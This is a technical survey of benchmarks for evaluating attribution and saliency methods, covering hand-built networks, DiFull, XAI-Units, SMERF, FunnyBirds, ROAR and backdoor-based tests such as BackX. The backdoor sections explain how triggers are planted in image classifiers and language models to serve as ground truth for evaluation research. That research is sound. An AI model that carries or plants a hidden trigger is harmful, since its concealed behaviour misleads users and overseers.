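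DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the network. It found the right pixels but often gave their scores the wrong sign. Its maps for a network trained on photographs also mixed positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels of similar colour, although nobody knows the correct scores for that network.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. IBA adds noise to an internal layer to find which positions the prediction needs. It ranked second of eight methods on the colour network but ninth of eleven on the white-pixel counter, where it beat only a constant map and a random one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on the counter.

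*AttributionLab* also compares its answer key with the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and records how the output changes. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.02 on the network that reacts to unknown colours and 0.42 on a version designed not to react to them. The researchers blame the unknown colours for the difference, which is plausible, but the answer key also changed, from only the positive pixels in the first case to all the coloured pixels in the second.

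For images made of known colours, this design removes residual dependence completely, since background pixels have no influence on the output. However, the network has learned nothing and responds only to individual pixels. Unlike a network that classifies X-rays, it doesn't have to combine edges into shapes or ignore a cluttered scene.

### Cutting off parts of a photograph

A less drastic approach keeps trained weights and natural photographs but controls which parts of the picture can reach a class score. It grew out of the grid pointing game, in which researchers arrange four photographs from different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. They run a method on one class and measure the share of its positive attribution that falls in the matching cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for cell $i$ is

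$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)}.$$

A map that spreads attribution evenly over the grid scores 0.25. The game uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that a cell is unlikely to contain evidence for another cell's class. However, an ordinary network takes the whole grid as input. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, one dog's fur may raise the score for the other breed, and a method that highlights both dogs may be right.

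*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. The test passes each cell through the convolutional layers separately and then to its own classification head, the final part of the network, which turns image features into class scores. The other cells have no connection to that head, so any attribution they receive is wrong.

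The top-left and bottom-right cells contain different photographs of the same class. When a method explains the top-left score, it should assign no attribution to the bottom-right photograph, even though the network would recognise the same class there. A map that divides its attribution evenly between the two photographs gets a score of 0.5.

A second version, DiPart, gives each cell its own head but leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, so features near a border can still affect the neighbouring cell's score. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network, and the results were similar.

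Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests from two networks to seven. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do well on different tests:

| Method | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients (input pixels) | Close to chance | Nearly perfect |
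| Gradient times input, integrated gradients (last convolutional layer) | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM (last convolutional layer) | Good | Highlights the disconnected copy |
| RISE (input pixels) | Poor | Inconsistent |

The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so gradient-based methods pass DiFull almost automatically. Occlusion also does well, because hiding a disconnected cell does not change the output. RISE fails because it averages over random masks, so a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it is visible along with pixels that affect the output.

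Grad-CAM gives each activation map a single weight and applies it at every position. In one example, the score depends on a butterfly in one cell, but Grad-CAM also highlights a butterfly in a disconnected cell because the same maps respond to it. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM have the same problem, but Layer-CAM avoids it by weighting each position separately.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. In an ordinary network that averages the last layer over all positions, this loses nothing, because every position has the same effect. Grad-CAM therefore fails on DiFull partly because of DiFull's unusual wiring. But as Rao and colleagues point out, the failure could matter in practice if a model learns to rely on one fixed region. For example, if a model responds to a hospital tag only in the top corner, Grad-CAM might also highlight similar lettering elsewhere.

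Layer-wise relevance propagation did well in both tests, but only with suitable rules. One setting controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. Values up to 0.01 gave poor results in the grid pointing game, especially for input pixels, while the commonly used 0.25 gave good ones. The method can also produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing its function can give high scores to pixels that have no influence.

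DiFull removes dependence on the other cells but doesn't identify which pixels matter inside the target cell. A map that colours the whole target cell evenly gets a perfect score, whether the network used the dog, the grass or a watermark. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the original work. DiFull is more realistic than *AttributionLab* because the photographs are natural and the network learned its weights from data, although no one would normally build a classifier this way.

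### Ten inputs and one behaviour

*XAI-Units* is modelled on unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program in isolation. Most of its tests for tabular data use ten input features and a small hand-built network with one known behaviour. In one test, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, a feature's weight depends on a category. For example, salary might count more towards a credit score for older clients than for younger ones.

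The designers derive the correct attribution for a feature by replacing it with a baseline value, usually zero, and calculating how much the output changes. The answer therefore depends on the baseline even when everything about the model is known. For the model $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input (3, 5), two baselines give these attributions:

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 5 |
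| (2, 2) | 2 | 3 |

With the first baseline $x_1$ is the more important feature, and with the second it is $x_2$. Neither answer is a mistake.

When features interact, the order of replacement matters too. Suppose that salary has a weight of 3 for older clients, coded as 1, and a weight of 1 for younger clients, coded as 0. For an older client with a salary of 2, the output is 6:

| What is set to zero first | Salary | Age category |
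|---|---|---|
| Salary | 6 | 0 |
| Age category | 2 | 4 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

*XAI-Units* uses the first row as the answer for interacting features. For cancelling features it uses the opposite order, replacing the category first. If a category cancels a contribution of 6, the answer key gives the cancelled feature +6 and the category −6, while Shapley values would be +3 and −3. Some of the error measured for an exact Shapley method therefore comes from the designers' choice of order.

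The average squared errors on the hand-built networks reflect these choices. The last test contains features for which a value of zero carries information:

| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
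| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

The figure of 11.899 reflects a real weakness of gradient times input, which always gives zero to a feature whose value is zero. The other differences are harder to interpret. On cancelled pairs, the gradient methods give both features zero, which is wrong according to the key. Zero would have been correct for both if the designers had replaced the features in the order they used for interactions.

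The designers provide correct attributions for simple "and" and "or" rules by dividing the change in output among the inputs that would have to flip. For an arbitrary logical formula, they found no suitable baseline and provide no correct attributions.

A test with irrelevant features also exposed a software bug. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, had an error of 62.9 when it should have had almost none. The researchers traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. After they corrected this, the error fell to zero. With a trained network, it would probably have been harder to tell the bug from a weakness of the method.

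Hand-built networks have no hidden dependences, but a network with ten inputs and a single behaviour is much simpler than a language model or an image classifier. *XAI-Units* also includes image and text tests that use trained networks. In one, a network classifies shapes on textured backgrounds that don't predict the label. Integrated gradients placed 95% of its score on or near the shape for a convolutional network but only 68% for a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that the transformer can more easily combine distant parts of the image. If so, some of the 32% placed elsewhere could be correct.

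The text test shows the same difficulty more clearly. Two versions of a one-billion-parameter language model learned to give a fixed reply whenever a rare word appeared, and both did so in 100% of the checks. The researchers then removed one token at a time and measured the rare word's share of the attribution. It was 1.00 for the first version, which they had trained more aggressively, and 0.08 for the second. Since this method directly measures changes in the output, the second version's output probably still depended heavily on other words, despite its perfect accuracy.

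### Synthetic images with trained networks

Fully synthetic data can make it easier to check what a trained network uses. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents a benchmark called SMERF, with images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image has a black background and may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all at random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are 12 combinations.

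The designers choose a rule, such as "positive only if both boxes are present", and train a small convolutional network on labelled images. They then use new images to measure its accuracy separately for each combination of boxes and letter. If the network is right on images with both boxes, whichever letter appears, and on images with only one box, its decisions follow the boxes and not the letter. The images of birds on sky and dogs on bamboo didn't allow this check, because each animal always appeared on the same background in the training data.

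Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on seven rules. They measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the relevant objects, and required a value above 0.5. Most methods did reasonably well on average when one object decided the answer, although all of them failed in some cases. When the answer depended on several objects, no method reached 0.5 on average. Many planted-shortcut tests use a single watermark or token, so their results may overstate how well methods handle rules that combine features.

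The check covers the network's decisions but not its confidence, which the letter could still affect. It also can't show whether the network uses a whole box or only its corners. SMERF removes most of the doubt about which object decides the answer, but not about which pixels matter or how much. Recognizing white shapes on black is also an easy visual task, and the methods' worst results were even lower with natural backgrounds.

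XAI-Bench, a 2021 benchmark for tabular data, relies more heavily on the data. According to *XAI-Units*, it generates features from common statistical distributions and derives the correct attributions from those distributions. These attributions are precise for the process that produced the data, but a trained model may approximate that process imperfectly or use correlated features differently, so the residual-dependence problem remains.

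### Measuring the answer on the trained model

The answer key can also come from experiments on the trained model itself. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, from 2026, builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth. FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines the class. To measure a part's importance, the designers remove it and record the change in the model's output:

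$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j).$$

The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on. The answer also reflects which parts the network uses, even when the network classifies badly. If a network identifies a species from its feet when the designers expected it to use the beak, the correct answer is the feet.

The 2026 framework applies this procedure to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, to sequences that trace the outlines of those silhouettes, and to tables with three features. It compares nine attribution methods with the measured answers, although not every method applies to every kind of data. A similarity of 1 means that two maps distribute importance identically:

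| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Outline sequences | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

The choice of measure matters a lot for the silhouettes. On a measure of how well a map separates important from unimportant positions, LIME scored 0.93 and the gradient method scored 0.50, which is chance level. The researchers attribute LIME's high score to its segments, which separate the bird from the background, even though LIME often credits the wrong part of the bird.

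The gradient method probably scores near-perfectly on tables because the test's measure of importance is almost the definition of a gradient. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and the designers measure its importance by lowering it one step. For the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, one step down changes the output by about 0.0003, while reducing $x$ to zero changes it by 0.993. Integrated gradients measures the second quantity, so a low similarity on this test doesn't show that its scores are wrong.

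Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that substitute for each other, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the bird. Every pixel in a part also gets the same score, although the network may use only the tip of a wing.

This approach measures residual dependence and includes it in the answer rather than removing it. This is much better than assuming that one feature deserves all the credit. It works because the designers can generate the same bird without a wing and train the network on such birds. Removing the lungs from a chest X-ray, by contrast, would produce an image unlike any that a network trained on real X-rays has seen.

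### Object detectors with an added condition

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, control what a model relies on while still using realistic images. They made 130 models, each combining a trained object detector with a second detector for some attribute. One model detects birds and checks whether the setting is a beach. It returns the original score for a bird on a beach and a reduced score for a bird anywhere else. The designers control the size of the reduction.

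The models cover 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on an object's colour or material, the background, and a person's apparent gender. Some are deliberately unusual, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Compared with a coloured square, these attributes are closer to the unknown shortcuts that worry developers.

Li and colleagues built the collection to test an AI agent that experiments on a model and describes in words what the model relies on. They did not use it to grade attribution maps, and it would need changes for that purpose. A map can highlight a beach, but it can't easily show that a vase's colour mattered and its shape did not. Gradients also can't pass through the second detector if it acts as a simple on-off switch, so gradient methods would miss the attribute because of how the model was assembled.

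The added condition guarantees that the attribute affects the score, but not that everything else is irrelevant. The bird detector is a trained network and may already respond to sand and water, apart from the reliance the designers added. The collection therefore uses natural attributes but loses some certainty about what the model relies on.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

The usual objection to these tests is that nobody deploys a network that counts coloured pixels. *AttributionLab* answers it with a definition. Let $F$ be a class of models that a method is supposed to explain, and let $M(f)$ measure how faithful the method's maps are for a model $f$. The method is faithful for the whole class, at a required level $\gamma$, if

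$$M(f) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in F.$$

No benchmark can establish that $M(f) \ge \gamma$ for every model, because nobody can check them all, but a single model with $M(f) < \gamma$ refutes the claim. A hand-built network is a good place to look for such a counterexample because its designers know which features it uses and can rule out that a low score came from the network using something else. Rao and colleagues similarly claim that a good score on DiFull is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

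The argument depends on whether the method is claimed to work on networks like the hand-built one. Many methods are claimed to work on any network with suitable layers, which includes the hand-built one. But a developer may care only about trained networks, which could be easier to explain. On the cancelling features in *XAI-Units*, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for a trained one. The researchers think that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. The trained network didn't fit the data perfectly, so the comparison is less exact, but it suggests that a hand-built network can exaggerate a weakness.

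A failure is evidence against only the version of the method that the researchers ran. Integrated gradients failed on *AttributionLab* with a black baseline but passed with a grey one, so the failure is evidence against a common default setting, not against the formula. The result can also depend on the threshold. LIME with Quickshift segments passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6.

Hand-built tests are most useful before a planted-shortcut test. They need no training, and they can expose programming errors and poor default settings that would otherwise look like properties of the trained model. If a method passes, the developer still has to find out whether it works on a network that learned from real data.

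## Using backdoored models and restoring the clean input

A backdoor is a network's learned response to one particular pattern, called the trigger. The network classifies images normally without the trigger, but when the trigger appears, it outputs a fixed class, called the target class, regardless of what else is in the image. Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker could hide one in a model. Backdoors are also useful for testing attribution methods, because the people who plant them know exactly where the trigger is.

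Researchers who add a backdoor trigger to an image also have an identical copy without it. To test a heatmap, they can replace the pixels it highlights with the corresponding pixels from the clean copy. If the highlighted pixels caused the backdoor's fixed answer, the network should return to its normal answer. Erasure tests instead cover the highlighted pixels with black or grey patches, which may change the network's answer for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

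### How a trigger resembles a planted shortcut

A trigger and a planted shortcut are both artificial features that predict a label in the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of the data's structure. During training, a trigger is therefore one more useful feature.

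Tests with backdoored models most resemble the earlier version in which Bastings and colleagues made the shortcut contradict the original label. A working trigger likewise overrides the rest of the image. But the network also has to classify ordinary photographs, as those models had to classify ordinary texts, so like them it probably still depends partly on the rest of the input when the trigger is present.

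### Rectangles around the highlights

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet classifiers. Half the classifiers responded to a single grey-scale square, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture and led to different target classes. The triggers were either in the bottom right corner or at random positions.

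For each heatmap, the researchers ran an edge detector and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They then calculated two main scores. The overlap is the area that the rectangle and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover together. The recovery rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly after the original pixels replace everything inside the rectangle. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with the smallest square in the corner:

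| Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.26 | 56% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 100% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 82% |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 93% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 99% |
| LIME | 0.57 | 97% |

Grad-CAM has the worst overlap and the best recovery rate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its highlighted region, which covered the trigger completely on this type of network. If a rectangle contains the whole trigger and the overlap is 0.16, the rectangle is about six times as large as the trigger. A method that highlighted the entire image would restore the clean image exactly and get the best possible recovery rate, though its overlap would be below 0.01.

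This weakens the study's main conclusion, that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers, but its average overlap did not exceed 0.70 on any of the 36 networks. On a ResNet-50 with triggers of different shapes in the corner, its recovery rate was 100% but its overlap was only 0.17. LIME evidently highlighted the trigger, but it often highlighted much else as well.

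The position of the trigger also mattered. Occlusion hides one block of pixels at a time, moving in fixed steps, so a trigger at a random position may fall across several blocks. With the largest square on a VGG-16, another convolutional network, occlusion had an overlap of 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was at random positions, a difference that a benchmark using only one corner would not have shown.

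### BackX

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, restore individual pixels instead of a rectangle. Their benchmark, BackX, works like this:

1. Prepare a network with a backdoor, and check that it classifies clean images well and responds reliably to the trigger.
2. Pair each clean test image with a copy that contains the trigger.
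3. Run the attribution method on the copy and rank its pixels.
4. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean image.
5. Run the network on the restored image and compare its output with the outputs for the other two.

Because the number of restored pixels is the same for every method, a method can't gain by highlighting a larger area.

The paper also proposes four criteria for judging benchmarks. A benchmark should not change the function of the model being explained, which counts against tests that retrain the model. It should use inputs like those the model was trained on, which counts against erasing pixels. It should provide a known answer to check attributions against, and its metric should be sensitive to differences in attribution quality.

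By these criteria, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4, the highest rating of any benchmark they consider, and the next best gets 3. The half-point lead means little, because a benchmark's designers are likely to choose criteria that their own design meets. For example, requiring the test to run on the model someone plans to deploy would favour erasure tests over BackX.

### Three measures of a restored image

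Trigger recall measures how much of the trigger a method found. If $T$ is the set of trigger pixels and $H_k$ the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, it is

$$\text{trigger recall} = \frac{|H_k \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

The attack success rate after restoration is the share of restored images that the network still assigns to the target class. A lower rate is better. It measures whether restoring the highlighted pixels changed the network's prediction, but not how close the prediction came to changing.

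The fractional logit change is more gradual. Let $z$ be the target class's logit. The measure compares three versions of the image:

$$\text{fractional logit change} = \frac{z(\text{restored}) - z(\text{clean})}{z(\text{triggered}) - z(\text{clean})}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10 with the trigger, 2 on the clean image and 4 after restoration. The trigger raised the logit by 8, and 2 of that 8 remains, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. Restoring every trigger pixel to its clean value gives 0. Restoring only pixels outside the trigger gives 1, because those pixels are already the same in the clean image.

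Subtracting the clean logit removes evidence for the target class that was in the image anyway. Imagine a second photograph that already resembles the target class, with a logit of 6. If the trigger again adds 8 and restoration again leaves 2 of those 8, a simple ratio would make the method look worse on this image:

| Image | Clean | Triggered | Restored | Restored divided by triggered | Fractional logit change |
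|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Second | 6 | 14 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

### A faithful map that scores 0.25

Subtracting the clean logit corrects the measurement, but the heatmap still explains the whole logit. In the first image, the logit is 10, and it would be 2 without the trigger. Parts of the photograph may have contributed strongly to that 2, and a faithful method should highlight them.

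Take a small additive model with a trigger of four pixels, each of which adds 2 to the target logit. One pixel in an animal's ear adds 3, and another pixel elsewhere subtracts 1. The clean logit is 2 and the triggered logit is 10, as before. A faithful method ranks the ear first, followed by the four trigger pixels. If the designers restore the top four pixels, they restore the ear and three trigger pixels. Restoring the ear changes nothing, so the logit falls to 4:

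| Method | Top four pixels | Trigger recall | Logit after restoration | Fractional logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ear, three trigger pixels | 75% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the ear | Four trigger pixels | 100% | 2 | 0 |

The method that leaves out a real influence scores better on both measures, so BackX tests how well a map explains the change from the clean image to the triggered one. A method can explain that change directly by using the clean image as its baseline. Integrated gradients would then give every pixel outside the trigger a score of zero, because those pixels equal the baseline, and the trigger's scores would add up to 8. But a developer investigating an unknown shortcut has no clean image to use.

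BackX uses only the ranking of the pixels, so weak scores spread over the photograph do not count against a method, as with precision at $k$ for text. The ear caused an error only because its effect was larger than a single trigger pixel's.

### Signed and absolute scores

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues apply BackX to nine attribution methods on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. They treat two choices as confounding factors when comparing methods: which of the model's outputs the method explains, and how the user processes the resulting scores.

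Taking absolute values is one such processing step, and its effect depends on the method. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the output. In a black-and-white trigger, the white pixels might have positive gradients and the black pixels negative ones, even though both support the target class. A signed ranking would then put the black pixels at the bottom, so absolute values make more sense for plain gradients.

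For integrated gradients, a negative score means that the pixel counts against the class. If the ear in the example lowered the target logit by 3, absolute values would rank it above the trigger, while signed scores would rank it last. A signed ranking puts the trigger last if the method explains the photograph's true class instead of the target class, because the trigger counts against the true class.

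### Rescoring the earlier benchmark

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, show how much such choices affected the earlier backdoor benchmark. They object that Lin and colleagues took absolute values for only some methods, used a fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as highlighted, and measured the overlap of rectangles instead of the highlighted pixels.

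Their revised version takes absolute gradients throughout. It selects as many pixels as the trigger contains and compares those pixels directly with the trigger. They tried both versions on a ResNet-18 with four triggers per dataset. The table gives each method's average rank among seven, where 1 is best:

| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, revised | GTSRB, original | GTSRB, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
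| Gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |

LIME went from almost last to first without any change to the networks or to LIME. For a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, its overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Ya and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two versions to the threshold.

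They also argue that the revised version is more faithful because its rankings agree across datasets. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a biased test can favour the same methods every time. The triggers here are compact patches, which suit methods that hide or score whole patches but not Grad-CAM, whose coarse heatmap can hardly outline a small patch in a small image.

In the revised results, the gradient method and guided backpropagation have identical overlaps, to three decimal places, in all eight settings. This looks like an error, because the two methods are different calculations. The software may have computed the plain gradient for both. If it did, their scores in the original version, such as 0.065 and 0.271 for one CIFAR-10 trigger, may differ mainly because absolute values were taken for one and not the other.

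### When other patterns set off the same response

Ya and colleagues make a more basic objection to the earlier benchmark, which assumes that only the trigger used in training activates the backdoor. They searched for other patterns that would lead the networks to the target class and found many that were far from the original trigger but had an even stronger effect. They also suspect that a network may learn only a small part of the trigger. A method that correctly highlighted just that part would then get a low score.

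Ya and colleagues repeated the revised test with three of the newly found patterns per dataset. On GTSRB, LIME's average overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.32, while occlusion's fell only from 0.77 to 0.62 and feature ablation's from 0.62 to 0.57. On average, feature ablation now ranked first and LIME third. They see this as evidence that the benchmark is unreliable.

The new patterns are weaker evidence than the possibility that the network learned only part of the trigger. This kind of search can also find patterns that fool ordinary networks, and finding them doesn't show that the network uses something else when the original trigger is present. LIME may also have done worse simply because its segments could match a square closely but not a less regular pattern. Running the same search on networks without a backdoor would help separate these explanations.

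Ya and colleagues propose training the network to limit its response to patterns other than the original trigger. Their procedure repeatedly looks for the pattern that is most effective and least like the trigger, then trains the network to stop responding to it. This should make the trigger a more reliable ground truth, but it also makes the network less like one that learned a shortcut through ordinary training.

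### Whether the objection applies to BackX

BackX also uses a trained network, which may not rely on every trigger pixel. Suppose a trigger has 16 pixels and the network responds to only four of them. A faithful method might rank those four first and fill the next 12 places with parts of the photograph. Its trigger recall would be only 25%, but restoring the four pixels would remove the whole response. The attack success rate would then fall to its normal level, and the fractional logit change would be 0.

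This objection therefore applies much less to the two measures based on the network's output than to trigger recall. If those two measures are good while recall is low, the network has probably learned only part of the trigger.

They have a different weakness when parts of the trigger can substitute for one another. If any four of the 16 trigger pixels are enough to activate the backdoor, a method that finds 12 leaves the attack success rate at 100%, the same as a method that finds none. Lin and colleagues saw something similar on AlexNet, an older image network, where the few trigger pixels that a nearly perfect detection missed still produced the wrong answer. The fractional logit change may show partial progress, but only if the logit falls gradually as the trigger disappears.

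A partly restored image is also slightly unusual. Lin and colleagues say that restoration avoids unfamiliar inputs because the network was trained on both clean and triggered images. That is true of the two complete images, but not of a photograph with only a quarter of the trigger. The problem is still smaller than with a blacked-out region, because every pixel comes from either the clean or the triggered image.

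Test designers could rely less on the trigger's outline by restoring its pixels to their clean values, one at a time or in small groups, and recording how far the logit falls. They could then compare this measured ranking with the attribution method's ranking, as FunnyBirds does for the parts of a bird.

None of the three measures detects false alarms. Even an edge detector could do well on all three if the trigger is a bright square, so BackX would also need a balanced control network.

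### Triggers and ordinary faults

Triggers may also be easier to find than the shortcuts developers worry about. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a 2023 study of tools for finding backdoors, notes that networks tend to learn backdoors as particularly strong associations. According to *Unmasking Backdoors*, the trigger token in backdoored language models dominates attention and gradients. By contrast, in the beer reviews that Zhou and colleagues altered, attention hardly distinguished the decisive articles from other words.

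Even strong triggers can be hard for people to identify. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) built on a benchmark in which people looked at visualisations of a network and chose its trigger from eight options. They were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Those visualisations were not attribution maps. The organisers acknowledge that many real faults probably don't resemble backdoors, and they regard such tests as a basic sanity check.

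## Removing features from the original data instead

Planted shortcuts, hand-built networks and backdoors all require test designers to change the data or the model. An erasure test uses the original data instead. If the features that an attribution method ranks highest matter to the model, removing them should lower its performance more than removing the same number of features at random.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on film reviews, and that masking a random 20% of the words lowers its accuracy to 85%, while masking the 20% that an attribution method ranks highest lowers it to 65%. The ranking evidently contains some information about which words matter to the classifier, and this test doesn't require knowing the correct attribution scores.

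### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as grey, and a photograph full of grey dots is an out-of-distribution input. The model may fail on it because it looks strange and not because the missing pixels were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

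| Test images | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Original | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Retrained on such images | 63.53% |

The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images. The original model's accuracy therefore collapsed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar, and a collapse after removing "important" pixels would be just as hard to interpret.

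Their answer is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and run the attribution method on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for several shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%.
3. For each share, train new models from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
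4. Compare the results with those for random rankings and for an edge detector.

On three image datasets, the gradient method, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad didn't help either. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random.

Retraining takes computing time, and the new model may use features that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the method may have selected uninformative pixels, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

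### When either of two words is enough

In the review "the film was great fun", either "great" or "fun" is enough to show that the reviewer liked the film. Imagine a dataset of five-word reviews like this one, half of them positive, and a model that relies almost entirely on the first of the two telling words. A faithful method gives "great" a high score, "film" a small one and "fun" none. These are the accuracies a new model could reach after the test masks two words per review:

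| How the test chooses the words | Masked words | Accuracy of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any two | 95% |
| By the original scores | "great" and "film" | 100% |
| By scores recomputed after each removal | "great", then "fun" | 50% |

Random masking hides both of the words that reveal the label in one review out of ten, and the retrained model can only guess the labels of those reviews. ROAR chooses which words to mask using the original model's attribution scores, and this always leaves "fun" visible. The retrained model can still use "fun" to predict the label, so the faithful method looks worse than random masking.

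Recursive ROAR, which Madsen, Meade and colleagues proposed in 2021, recomputes the scores. It masks some of the words, trains a new model on the masked texts, runs the attribution method on that model and masks more words according to the new scores. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to use "fun", and a faithful method will highlight "fun".

They validated the repair on a synthetic problem from the original ROAR study. Each example has 16 features:

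$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The label depends on $z$, while $\eta$ is noise that all the features share and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is additional noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal, and they partly duplicate one another. The ideal order removes these four first. Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as importance scores. Recursive ROAR produced the same accuracy curve as the ideal order, while ordinary ROAR produced a worse one.

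The ideal order ranks features by how informative they are about the label, which is not quite the same as how much the model uses them. The other 12 features contain the shared noise, so a linear model can use them as suppressors to cancel $\eta$. This probably explains why Hooker and colleagues saw the original model's accuracy fall quickly when they removed those 12 first. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so accuracy under ROAR didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone. The validation supports the repair for redundancy, but its ideal order assumes that suppressors are unimportant.

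### Eight datasets and one summary score

Madsen and colleagues summarise a Recursive ROAR curve by its relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the share of words masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the model's performance when the method chooses the words, and $b_i$ its performance when they are random. At the last step, $I$, every word is masked. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}.$$

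The RACU is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the performance with all words masked. For example, suppose that with 0%, 50% and 100% of the words masked, performance is 90, 80 and 50 under random masking and 90, 60 and 50 under the method's masking. The areas are 10 and 25, so the RACU is 40%. A method no better than random gets 0%, and a worse one gets a negative score.

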